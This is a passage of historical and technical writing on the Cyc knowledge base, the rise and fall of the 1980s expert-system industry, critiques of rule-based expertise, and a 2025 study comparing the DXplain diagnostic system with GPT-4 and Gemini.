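Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium of American computer companies. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to work through a one-volume desk encyclopedia. A small group would encode 400 articles, each of a different type. Ten to fifty lightly trained people would then add the other 30,000 or so by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team allowed a day per paragraph, for a total of about 30,000 days, or 150 person-years.

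The Cyc team cared more about what an article's author had assumed readers already knew than about the facts in the article. One of the first articles described coke, a fuel used in extracting metal from ore, without explaining why anyone would extract the metal. The team therefore added that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the inputs. Another test was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs the information that people react only to events they know about, that they must be alive to do so, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their enemies.

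Lenat expected the work to get easier. In 1985 each article needed dozens of new common-sense frames, but he predicted that after a few thousand articles, only about one article in ten would need a new frame. Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that the system would then learn faster by reading than from people typing in knowledge, and that it would do its own research once it had caught up with human knowledge. They thought fewer than a million frames would bring a large improvement and would take about $50 million and 200 person-years over a decade. The million came from rough estimates, such as 30,000 articles at 30 frames each, or four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21.

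Lenat did not think Cyc was likely to succeed. The profile *DOUG LENAT* quotes him on the appeal of even a "2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works".

### CycL, microtheories and 1,100 reasoners

Cyc started with frames, but by the late 1980s the team had moved to a logical language, CycL. Two simplified assertions look like this:

```
(isa Dee Person)
      Dee is a person

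(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y))
         (loves ?X ?Y))
      if X is a person and a parent of Y, then X loves Y
```

CycL is a higher-order logic, meaning it allows statements about other statements. It can record both that Napoleon is dead and that Wellington believes Napoleon is dead. Standard description logics leave this out to keep reasoning manageable.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the fullest recent account of the system. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of neural networks.) Nearly every assertion in Cyc holds only by default, so the program collects arguments for and against each possible answer and then applies rules about which to prefer. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc prefers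 the more specific argument and answers Basque. The same rule settles the case of Pip the penguin, but Cyc needs further rules for Nixon the Quaker Republican because neither group includes the other.

Each assertion belongs to a microtheory, a named context with its own assumptions. Cyc can name several Jedi in the StarWars microtheory and answer that there are none in RealWorld without contradicting itself. Microtheories also inherit from more general ones, so the one for Canadian professional hockey doesn't have to repeat assertions about hockey or Canadian sport. When a new assertion conflicts with an old one, a software tool alerts the author, who can usually put the two in different microtheories. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared this with the practice of physicists, who for decades used inconsistent wave and particle models of light.

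The drawback is that someone has to decide where each assertion belongs. In a 2010 study using a version of Cyc for researchers, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran found that this could take a trained person several minutes. Cyc also records who added each assertion, when, and from what source, according to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024).

Reasoning in such a rich language is very slow. Cyc therefore stores many assertions in several forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to follow a chain of dozens of "is located in" links. One of Cyc's reasoners stores the start and end of every such chain in advance and looks the answer up. Another solves sets of linear equations, and another balances chemical equations. At each step, Cyc uses the most efficient reasoner that can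 make progress, until it solves the problem or runs out of time. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

The general theorem prover remained as a last resort. Lenat disclosed in 2023 that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that his team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

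So Cyc avoided the computational cliff that Brachman and Levesque had described only where someone had written a suitable reasoner. When a new application runs too slowly, Cycorp, which took over the project from MCC in 1995, shows human experts the program's long chain of reasoning and asks how they avoid it. Cycorp often turns the answer into another reasoner. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore applies to reasoning methods as well as facts.

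### One inference, step by step

Lenat and Marcus give an example that any parent could follow. Pat sees her daughter Dee take her first step. Is Pat smiling? Cyc needs six rules:

```
R1   People love their children.
R2   If you learn that someone you love has achieved something
     significant, you are happy.
R3   When something makes you happy, you smile.
R4   Taking a first step is a significant achievement.
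R5   If you see an event, you know who did what.
R6   A daughter is a child.
```

The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to establish and looks for a contradiction:

```
1   Pat is not smiling.                        assumption
2   Dee is Pat's child.                        R6
3   Pat loves Dee.                             R1 and 2
4   Pat knows that Dee took her first step.    R5
5   Dee has achieved something significant.    R4
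6   Pat is happy.                              R2, 3, 4 and 5
7   Pat is smiling.                            R3 and 6
```

Line 7 contradicts line 1, so Cyc rejects the assumption and answers yes. The seven lines also serve as its explanation.

Each rule has exceptions, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof. If each of the six rules held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only 74 per cent of the time. Cyc often builds arguments of a hundred steps, and even if each of a hundred independent rules held 99 per cent of the time, all of them would hold only 37 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong in this way. Cyc's main protection is to look for counter-arguments, which works only if someone has entered the relevant exceptions.

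### The owl and the encyclopedia

In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued for scale, on the grounds that AI already understood reasoning well enough and lacked only knowledge. They also argued that nobody could combine expert systems without a shared base of common sense, because each system simplified the world differently. A factory scheduling program, for example, cannot work out how a hole in a milling machine's base plate affects the day's jobs, though most people would see that the machine could still handle large parts.

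Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, replied in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991). He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad claims about knowledge straight to an engineering plan, without explaining what knowledge is or how a symbol comes to mean something.

Two of Smith's points challenged Cyc's basic plan. First, the meaning of what people say depends on their situation. "It is raining here now" is true at some places and times and false at others. An encyclopedia can avoid such sentences, but anything that acts in the world depends on them. Second, he thought that a system needs to take part in the world before its symbols can mean anything to the system itself. The word "water" in an encyclopedia is about water because its readers have dealt with water. Lenat and colleagues had assumed the reverse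 in 1985, when they described Cyc's entries as "nothing more than their set of interconnections".

Lenat and Feigenbaum had little patience with such questions. They thought theory had never driven a young science forward, and that the way to find out was to build the knowledge base and see the results. Microtheories later partly answered the point about situations, since they let Cyc reason about times and places as contexts. But something outside the knowledge base still has to specify which context the program is in.

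Later events challenged both sides. Language models became broadly competent mostly from text, with hardly any participation in the world, so participation matters less for competence than Smith's argument suggests. (Whether their symbols mean anything to them is a separate question.) But Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's vain hopes, and had insisted that people must enter a large knowledge base by hand before fast learning could begin. They were right that breadth mattered, but wrong that people had to supply it by hand first.

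### What it cost

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after about 100 person-years of work, Cyc had 100,000 concepts and a million hand-made axioms. Liu puts the eventual totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. By these figures, Cyc took ten times the labour forecast in 1987 and four times the money, before adjusting for inflation.

Published costs differ, partly because they refer to different dates. Liu also gives a total of $60 million as of 2002, of which $25 million came from the military. Lenat and Marcus describe about 50 people working for four decades, or 2,000 person-years. At Liu's estimate of $100,000 per person-year, that would cost $200 million, so the Cyc team alone accounts for the larger figure, without the other projects at MCC.

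The number of assertions is harder to interpret. At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years comes to 4 million hours, or eight minutes per assertion. Yet Liu reports the team's own estimate that each rule took about 80 minutes to write, test and debug. Most of the 30 million entries must therefore have been much simpler than those rules, or have needed a lot of help from software. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Marcus's statement that almost all of them are general rules written by hand.

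Cyc never reached the learning stage. Lenat expected it around 1995 and later postponed the date. Liu found no sign that, by 2025, Cyc could learn on its own by reading.

### Tests and customers

One well-documented public test of Cyc was Project Halo, funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan. In 2003 Cycorp, SRI International and the German firm Ontoprise each had four months to formalise 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their systems answered 100 new questions modelled on the Advanced Placement exam, which American school pupils take for university credit. The teams translated the questions into formal language by hand, and chemistry professors marked the answers and explanations.

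"Project Halo: Towards a Digital Aristotle" (Friedland et al., 2004) reported that all three systems performed about as well as the median human candidate. Formalising the textbook material cost roughly $10,000 a page. Cycorp's system was the slowest, and its common-sense knowledge gave it no visible advantage over the other two. But the test covered textbook chemistry, where common sense helps least. Aristo, a system from Allen's later research institute, relied mainly on language models instead, and in 2019 it correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam.

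Nobody has published a comparable test of Cyc's common sense. Marcus himself, writing with Ernest Davis in 2015, complained that no one had systematically evaluated what Cyc contained or could do. Liu mentions an early error in which Cyc concluded that a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because its knowledge base included the fact that bronze stays bronze when it melts but not that a statue needs its shape.

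Cycorp nevertheless found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system for the Cleveland Clinic that found patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation that drains fluid from around the heart), and Cyc was supposed to list the patients and explain why it chose each one. Lenat said in 2019 that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used on the clinic's queries were already in the knowledge base. If that is right, it is the best evidence that Cyc's breadth was useful. Other users included Goldman Sachs and American intelligence agencies. Liu judges that every known commercial use relied on ordinary methods of search, data integration and expert systems, like those IBM and Oracle sold.

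### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

In July 2023, a month before Lenat died, he and Marcus argued that language models were trained to be plausible but not necessarily correct, and that a trustworthy general AI would have to combine them with a system like Cyc. They listed 16 abilities that it would need:

| Ability | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Give its reasons for any answer, down to basic facts and their sources |
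| Deduction | Draw the conclusions people would draw, and notice contradictions |
| Induction | Generalise from cases, and estimate how long a fact is likely to stay true |
| Analogy | Compare things from unrelated subjects |
| Abduction | Infer the best explanation of what it observes |
| Theory of mind | Model what other people know and want, and its own abilities |
| Quantifiers | Understand that all Swedes share a king but not a mother |
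| Modal statements | Handle hopes, beliefs and fears, even nested ones |
| Defeasibility | Revise earlier answers when new information arrives |
| Pro and con arguments | Weigh the options where no answer is clearly right |
| Contexts | Know where, when and for whom a statement holds |
| Meta-knowledge | Know what it does not know, and change tactics when stuck |
| Explicit ethics | Follow principles that everyone it affects can inspect |
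| Speed | Respond quickly enough for the task |
| Language and body | Converse, perceive and move as far as the task requires |
| Breadth and depth | Share people's background knowledge and look up the rest |

The list favours what Cyc was built to do, but they conceded that Cyc often lacked the necessary knowledge and was slower and worse at conversation than ChatGPT.

Their five suggestions for joining the two included using Cyc to check a language model's statements and reject invented ones, and having each system argue for the opposite of the other's answer. Cyc could also improve the model's training text by adding millions or billions of common-sense statements too obvious for anyone to write down, and by filtering out falsehoods.

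In the other direction, a language model could translate English into CycL, proposing new assertions for Cyc to check against its existing ones. Cyc can turn its own assertions into stilted English, which would supply matched pairs of CycL and English sentences for correcting the model's translations. The model could also make Cyc's English more natural.

Fourth, Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the model. Finally, it could supply explanations. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of which were noise, and searched for a chain of causes behind each. One chain connected a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. Such chains also led to predictions, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could check in patients' records.

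Most of these ideas depend on translation, since Cyc can only check sentences written in CycL. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into CycL the question of whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked convincing, but it left out "you" and made the date the thing that touched the object. Using Cyc for explanations has a further weakness, because Cyc may find a good argument for a model's answer that isn't how the model reached it.

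### Since 2023

No working combination of Cyc and a language model has appeared in print. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues call it "purely an idea for the future" in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025). They instead pair a language model with s(CASP), an open-source reasoner simpler than Cyc that handles rules with exceptions and works backward from a question. In their chatbots, the language model translates the user's words into logical facts, s(CASP) reasons with them, and the model puts the result into English. One bot can move a conversation from *Titanic* to *Catch Me If You Can* because a rule links films that share an actor.

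Tudor and colleagues match s(CASP) to all 16 abilities and argue that Cyc's 1,100 reasoners add heavy overhead. But a few rules about films fall far short of the breadth that Lenat thought essential. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes the lack of a large common-sense knowledge base as a continuing obstacle to practical AI and discusses what a successor to Cyc should contain.

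Later results count against Lenat and Marcus's claim about reasoning. They described chatbots as "remembering and espousing" more than inferring, and thought their ability to extend patterns was poor compared with the new, multi-step inferences that people make. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were new, so it cannot have remembered the solutions. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's logic is higher-order, like CycL's. Cyc's general prover had to search for each proof itself and timed out, whereas in AlphaProof a neural network guided the search and Lean only had to check the result. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new Olympiad problems,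 with proofs in ordinary English.

Their complaint about invented answers has held up better. Two years later, Tudor and colleagues still gave it as a reason to pair language models with a symbolic reasoner.

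## Why the expert-system industry declined

Cycorp lasted partly because it stayed small and relied on a few steady customers, but most companies that sold expert systems in the 1980s did not. The industry barely existed in 1980 and was a press sensation by 1985, but from 1987 its best-known firms lost money, merged or closed. The programs did rather better than the companies that sold them, although many people concluded that the technology had failed.

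### Shells, Lisp machines and government money

The industry began in university laboratories. Feigenbaum helped to found IntelliGenetics in 1980 to sell genetics software, and a year later he joined Lenat and other Stanford researchers in founding Teknowledge. IntelliGenetics soon saw more promise in the idea behind EMYCIN, an inference engine without the medical knowledge. It built a shell called KEE and changed its name to IntelliCorp. John McDermott, who wrote XCON, helped to found the Carnegie Group. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, traced the finances of these firms, which people in the trade called the "Gang of Four":

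| Firm | Founded | Funding by 1986 | Main shell | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | Turned to customer-service software |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | Made its last profit in 1989 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | S.1 | Lost $10 million in 1988, then merged |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |

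Some customers profited from their expert systems. Inference built the Authorizer's Assistant for American Express, which advised staff on whether to approve a card purchase. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. The gain in productivity alone gave American Express a return of 45 to 67 per cent a year on its investment.

Many of these products ran on Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred. In Lisp, each piece of data carries a tag that states its type, such as number or list, and the program checks the tags as it runs. Ordinary computers of the 1970s needed many extra instructions to do this and had too little memory for large Lisp programs. Engineers at MIT built a machine with hardware suited to Lisp, and in 1980 two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), formed to sell it. LMI's first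 machines cost $100,000 each and KEE cost $60,000, so equipping a single developer could cost $160,000.

Governments also invested heavily. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason with logic and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented it as a threat to American industry in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded two companies that would benefit, called for a national programme in response. Britain replied with the Alvey programme, worth £350 million. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and, according to its historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised military products such as a self-driving vehicle, and assumed that expert systems would be ready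 for large-scale use once computers became faster.

Much of the money reached the shell vendors through aerospace firms that wanted to learn about AI. Phillips argues that this created an artificial market for tools. Brad Allen, an early employee of Inference, remembered the company taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began to ship. But these buyers were mostly research groups trying out a new idea, and few went on to order copies for the rest of their organisations.

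### A winter forecast in advance

Some researchers feared a decline before it came. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 meeting of the main American AI society. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott of XCON, who was also on the panel) feared that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He described a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went out of business, and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow an atomic war.

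The hardware companies declined first. In 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth about $200 million, of which Symbolics had 58 per cent and LMI 13 per cent. LMI had raised about $40 million from investors and employed 170 people, but it had not made a profit since 1980, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues reported in *Expert systems* (1988) that by the following year Symbolics had suffered a dramatic reversal and that all of the Gang of Four had made losses and cut staff.

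DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing funding towards numerical work. The cuts did lasting damage to firms that depended on defence contracts. When the Carnegie Group lost its defence business in 1992, it lost 40 per cent of its revenue and laid off a fifth of its staff. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran its full term and ended in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. It had built parallel computers that ran logic programs, but Japanese computer makers saw no market for them.

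In 1986, forecasters predicted that the AI market would be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion in 1990. Phillips found actual revenues of around $400 million, between a fifth and a thirtieth of those figures.

Still, McDermott's worst case did not quite happen. All four shell companies survived in some form until the late 1990s. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), a trade newsletter, estimated that American vendors of expert-system tools earned about $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989. It acknowledged that its methods were rough, but it plausibly attributed most of the growth to tools for mainframes, the large central computers on which companies kept their records. Income from these tools doubled from $11 million to $22 million.

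The newsletter declared the AI winter over and predicted that Aion, the leading seller of mainframe tools, would reach sales of more than $30 million. It also predicted, more accurately, that people would stop saying "expert systems". Two years later Aion merged with its closest rival, and in 1995 a data-warehousing company absorbed them both.

### What happened to the programs

Customers can keep using an expert system after its vendor collapses. For *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) took commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987 and telephoned the organisations that owned them to ask how the systems had fared by 1992. About a third were thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

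Gill found that expert systems fell out of use mainly because users did not accept them, developers left, organisations struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it, or organisations changed what they wanted. Poor technical performance and poor financial returns explained fewer of the cases. A change in what an organisation wants may have little to do with AI, as in an airline project that Phillips describes. Northwest Orient was building SeatAdvisor, a KEE program for getting the best price for each seat, when it merged with Republic Airlines. The merged company judged the project a distraction and stopped it.

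Gill's survey is the best evidence available, but it relied on owners' accounts, and owners may prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than their own program. It also had no comparison group. Companies retire ordinary software too, and it is hard to say whether a third is a poor result without knowing how much ordinary software from the mid-1980s was still running in 1992. A catalogue of commercial applications also leaves out most of the projects that never became applications. Johnson and colleagues thought such failures were still too common in 1988.

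Surveys differ on how widely expert systems were used. Johnson and colleagues contacted 29 banks known for their work on expert systems and found working systems in 19. At Banque Hervet in France, an expert system cut the time for a small-business loan decision from ten days to an hour and a half. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use, though companies rarely publish accounts of systems they have dropped. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations in general, found very little use, often in routine roles. The technology evidently worked for many of the organisations that tried hard to use it, but it did not spread far beyond them.

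### Weighing the explanations

The first failures came when they did because general-purpose computers overtook specialised hardware. Ordinary processors were doubling in speed about every eighteen months, so a Lisp machine that ran Lisp four times as fast as a general-purpose computer would lose its lead in three years unless its makers improved it as quickly. Symbolics and LMI had far less money for this than the makers of general-purpose chips. By 1988 a Sun Microsystems workstation was good enough for developing AI software. Competition from faster hardware can't explain the whole decline, because companies that sold expert-system shells for personal computers and mainframes faded as well.

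Poor fit with company software did more general harm. An expert system usually needed data from a company's existing databases, but most of the early shells were written in Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, so someone had to build a connection between the two. MYCIN had been isolated in its hospital in a similar way. Feigenbaum remembered trying to move IntelliCorp's software from the research group at Shell to the department that ran Shell's computers. The manager there had already struggled to get approval for one new piece of software and thought adding Lisp was crazy. By 1989 the leading vendors had rewritten their products in the common language C or for mainframes, but compatibility, though necessary, did not create enough demand to save them.

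The people who built expert systems strongly support the knowledge acquisition bottleneck as an explanation for the decline. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of industry veterans, Feigenbaum recalls asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what Japan had learned about expert systems. He answered that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". Gill's results don't contradict this, because the systems in the catalogue had already got past the bottleneck, which limited how many systems anyone finished.

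Maintenance cost is easier to find in Gill's results, although he classes it as a managerial problem. When a developer left, the organisation lost the person who understood the rules. Paul Harmon, who edited the trade newsletter, thought a knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two without constant attention. According to Feigenbaum, maintaining XCON cost DEC $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, and few companies had savings like DEC's to offset that.

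Brittleness contributed less directly to the decline. If abrupt errors had been the main problem, Gill should have found more systems that owners dropped for poor performance. Builders avoided such errors by keeping each system narrow, which limited its buyers. A broader system would have had more potential buyers but would have lacked the knowledge to be useful to any of them.

Hype and government money made the fall so steep because they drew in investors who expected a market ten times larger than the real one, and led vendors to hire for it. But ordinary companies also failed to make up for the drop in government purchases, which hype and government money do not explain.

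Better statistical methods came too late to cause the bust. In 1990 Cutter Information Corp. noted that researchers were very interested in neural networks but that there were few commercial applications. In 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, which used a neural network trained on past transactions to detect card fraud. Its job was close to that of the Authorizer's Assistant. Competition from learned methods during the 1990s helps to explain why expert systems did not recover, at least in fields with plenty of recorded examples.

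### Why databases thrived

The historian Thomas Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that relational databases, which store information in linked tables, started out much as expert systems did. Both began with bold ideas that many people doubted, went through impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Oracle, one of the database start-ups, became one of the world's most successful companies.

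The veterans at the museum's meeting suggested two differences between databases and expert systems that seem to explain the decline of expert systems better than several popular accounts do. Database vendors had a common language, SQL, so programmers could carry their skills from one product to another, whereas every expert-system shell had its own way of writing rules. Databases also replaced something that every company already had, while most companies had no existing system for storing expertise and had never set aside money for one. Academic founders and complexity look like weaker explanations because database companies succeeded despite both. Installing large business software often costs several times its purchase price.

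A third difference is what the buyer has to add. A company that installs a database fills it with customers, orders and payments, which its clerks already record. A company that installs a shell has to find an expert, interview the expert for months, test the rules and then keep revising them. The company has to repeat this work for each new system. Shell sales therefore led vendors into consulting, where income grows only as fast as the number of consultants. In the second half of 1985, Teknowledge earned half its revenue from services and only a quarter from software.

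Feigenbaum said at the meeting, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." The shell companies had sold inference engines and left their customers to supply the knowledge, which mattered more according to his Knowledge Principle.

### Whether expertise consists of rules

Some critics thought expert systems had a more basic problem than their business models. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that people rely on rules mainly when they are learning. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver hears and feels when to change, without consulting any rule. On this view, when a knowledge engineer presses an expert for rules, the expert goes back to what beginners learn, and the resulting program can be competent but not expert.

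The Dreyfus brothers supported this with an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The arithmetic should have left him little capacity for step-by-step analysis, yet he more than held his own. The result suggests that strong players recognise good moves instead of working them out. The experiment involved only one player, though, and it doesn't rule out a set of rules that could produce the same moves.

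Harry Collins, a British sociologist, drew attention to knowledge that nobody writes down. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of those he followed succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that expert systems seem to work because their users supply the knowledge the systems lack. A pocket calculator will convert a height of 5 feet 9 inches into 175.26 centimetres, and the user knows to say 175. Similarly, MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient, which a doctor would have known to reject.

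The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years from 1986 onwards observing the people who built expert systems. She reported in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that they treated knowledge as a substance they could extract from one person and put into a machine. They also tended to count only programming as real work, leaving out the meetings and conversations it depended on. This affected a later project, a system to explain migraine to patients. The system took its knowledge mainly from doctors, and Forsythe found that it did not address the fear of a brain tumour, which many people with severe headaches have.

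The builders usually replied that a program need not think like an expert to be useful, and they could point to MYCIN's results against Stanford's specialists. They also knew that experts could not simply recite their rules, so they showed the experts each version's mistakes and asked for corrections, as they did with XCON. Others made more modest claims. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that some people preferred the term "knowledge systems" because it left open whether the contents amounted to expertise. They observed that a payroll program also contains knowledge of accounting and taxes.

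Both sides were partly right. MYCIN's rules matched the specialists, but only after a person had prepared the facts of each case. Forsythe and Collins were right that such work matters, and the lack of user acceptance that Gill found is the sort of trouble they would have expected. The Dreyfus brothers have the most mixed record. As their account of rules would suggest, programs that learn from examples have overtaken rule-based ones in many fields where people rely on recognition. But Phillips reports that their broader claim was that no machine could copy human intelligence, because computers process information in too structured a way. Neural networks, which store no explicit rules, have made that argument hard to defend.

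### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on programs that learn by trial and error, argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds back progress. In the long run, he wrote, the most successful methods are search and learning, which are general and can use ever more computing power.

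Sutton's examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by examining huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that learned from recordings overtook programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Feigenbaum had drawn the opposite conclusion from DENDRAL when computers were too slow for general search, but Sutton's point is that computers became faster.

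Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to scan the whole picture with the same small pattern detector, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Max Welling, a Dutch machine-learning researcher, objected that learning from examples works best with plenty of data, and that built-in knowledge remains valuable when data are scarce. Language models also complicate the lesson, since they learn from text that already contains much of what people know.

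Sutton's essay is a persuasive account of why expert systems lost researchers' attention to other methods. It explains much less about the bust of 1987, since no learning program was then ready to replace the Authorizer's Assistant. It also doesn't show that DEC was wrong to build XCON. DEC had computers to ship in 1980, and a program trained on past orders would have had no information about the models DEC introduced the next year.

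The lesson also applies poorly where people set the rules. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess in 2017 without any human games, but its designers gave it the exact rules. Learning them from examples would have had no benefit. Tax law and a bank's lending policy are similar, because a program must follow them exactly to be correct.

### What survived under other names

Most of the expert systems that survived as products deal with knowledge of this kind. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, the shell of the 1980s was what people now call a rules engine. In the 1990s several old expert-system vendors began to sell their software for "business rules". Harmon explained at the museum's meeting that this was easier because a business-rules team takes procedures already printed in a company's manuals and writes them as if-then statements, instead of interviewing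 experts about their judgement. The buyers were mostly banks, insurers and government agencies. Harmon recalled that Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on its rules, but added that this had evidently not done the bank much good.

Some later rule engines can be traced to the expert-system industry's software. FICO, the credit-scoring company, sells a rule engine called Blaze Advisor that began at Neuron Data, which sold expert-system shells in the 1980s. NASA could not run Inference's ART on ordinary computers, so it wrote its own version, CLIPS, which it licensed cheaply and which spread widely. Drools, a popular open-source engine, was built around Rete, the matching algorithm behind XCON.

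Other descendants lost the label, and the veterans counted tax-preparation programs such as TurboTax among them. Brian McCune, whose company had worked on military AI, said that officials defending DARPA's AI budget in 1989 credited a single logistics program with saving enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. The claim came from interested parties, but it evidently helped keep the funding. SNOMED CT spread through hospitals long after the companies selling expert-system shells had gone.

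Feigenbaum told the meeting about a tutorial he had given in the mid-1980s that some Oracle engineers attended. By the afternoon coffee break, the engineers had decided that the technique was simple enough to build into their own database and that they did not need to buy it from anyone.

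## Language models compared with expert systems, and used to write them

Some medical expert systems have outlasted the companies that sold them. DXplain, which the Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital built in the 1980s, still suggests diagnoses that doctors may not have considered. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with two language models on the same 36 patient cases.

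### How DXplain ranks diseases

DXplain's knowledge base has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and a vocabulary of over 6,100 clinical findings, including symptoms and laboratory results. Hundreds of thousands of entries link the findings to the diseases. A doctor enters what is known about the patient, and the program returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain it. Clicking a disease shows which findings support it and which other findings would strengthen the case for it.

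Feldman and colleagues call the scoring "quasiprobabilistic". A finding can count for or against a disease, with more or less weight, and when the evidence is weak the program ranks common diseases above rare ones. In an example with invented numbers, a common infection starts with 3 points and a rare blood disorder with none. Fever, chills and anaemia fit both and add 1 point each, so the infection leads 6 to 3. An unusual protein in the blood then adds 5 points only to the rare disorder, which moves ahead 8 to 6. If nobody has entered the link between the protein and the disorder, the disorder stays in second place.

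### Thirty-six unpublished cases

Three academic medical centres wrote the cases from real patients and removed anything that would make the diagnosis obvious. The DXplain team received the cases more than 20 years ago and never used them to build the program. Internet searches found no trace of them, so the language models had probably not seen the answers in training.

The language models could read each case as text, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary. Six doctors from outside the DXplain team therefore marked the findings, with three doctors assigned to each case. Feldman and Hoffer, who did not know the diagnoses, translated the findings that at least two doctors had marked into DXplain's terms. They ran DXplain once with all the findings and once with only those the doctors thought relevant.

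The language models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, in their versions of March 2024. The team asked each for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. It then counted the cases in which the right diagnosis appeared in the first 25, and those in which it appeared in the first five:

| System | No laboratory results: in top 25 | In top 5 | With laboratory results: in top 25 | In top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
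| DXplain, all findings | 20 | 10 | 26 | 14 |
| DXplain, relevant findings | 18 | 10 | 23 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 7 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 | 10 | 21 | 8 |

DXplain with all the findings came first or tied for first in every column, but its lead in the top 25 was only three to six cases, and none of the differences was statistically significant. How the question is put may matter as much as which system answers it. In a 2024 study that Feldman and colleagues cite, G. W. Rutledge gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the right diagnosis among its first six answers in about 22 (61 per cent). Feldman and colleagues found it among the first five in only 13. They regard the two studies as agreeing, because GPT-4's full list of 25 contained the right diagnosis in 23 cases in their own test, but it ranked much higher in Rutledge's.

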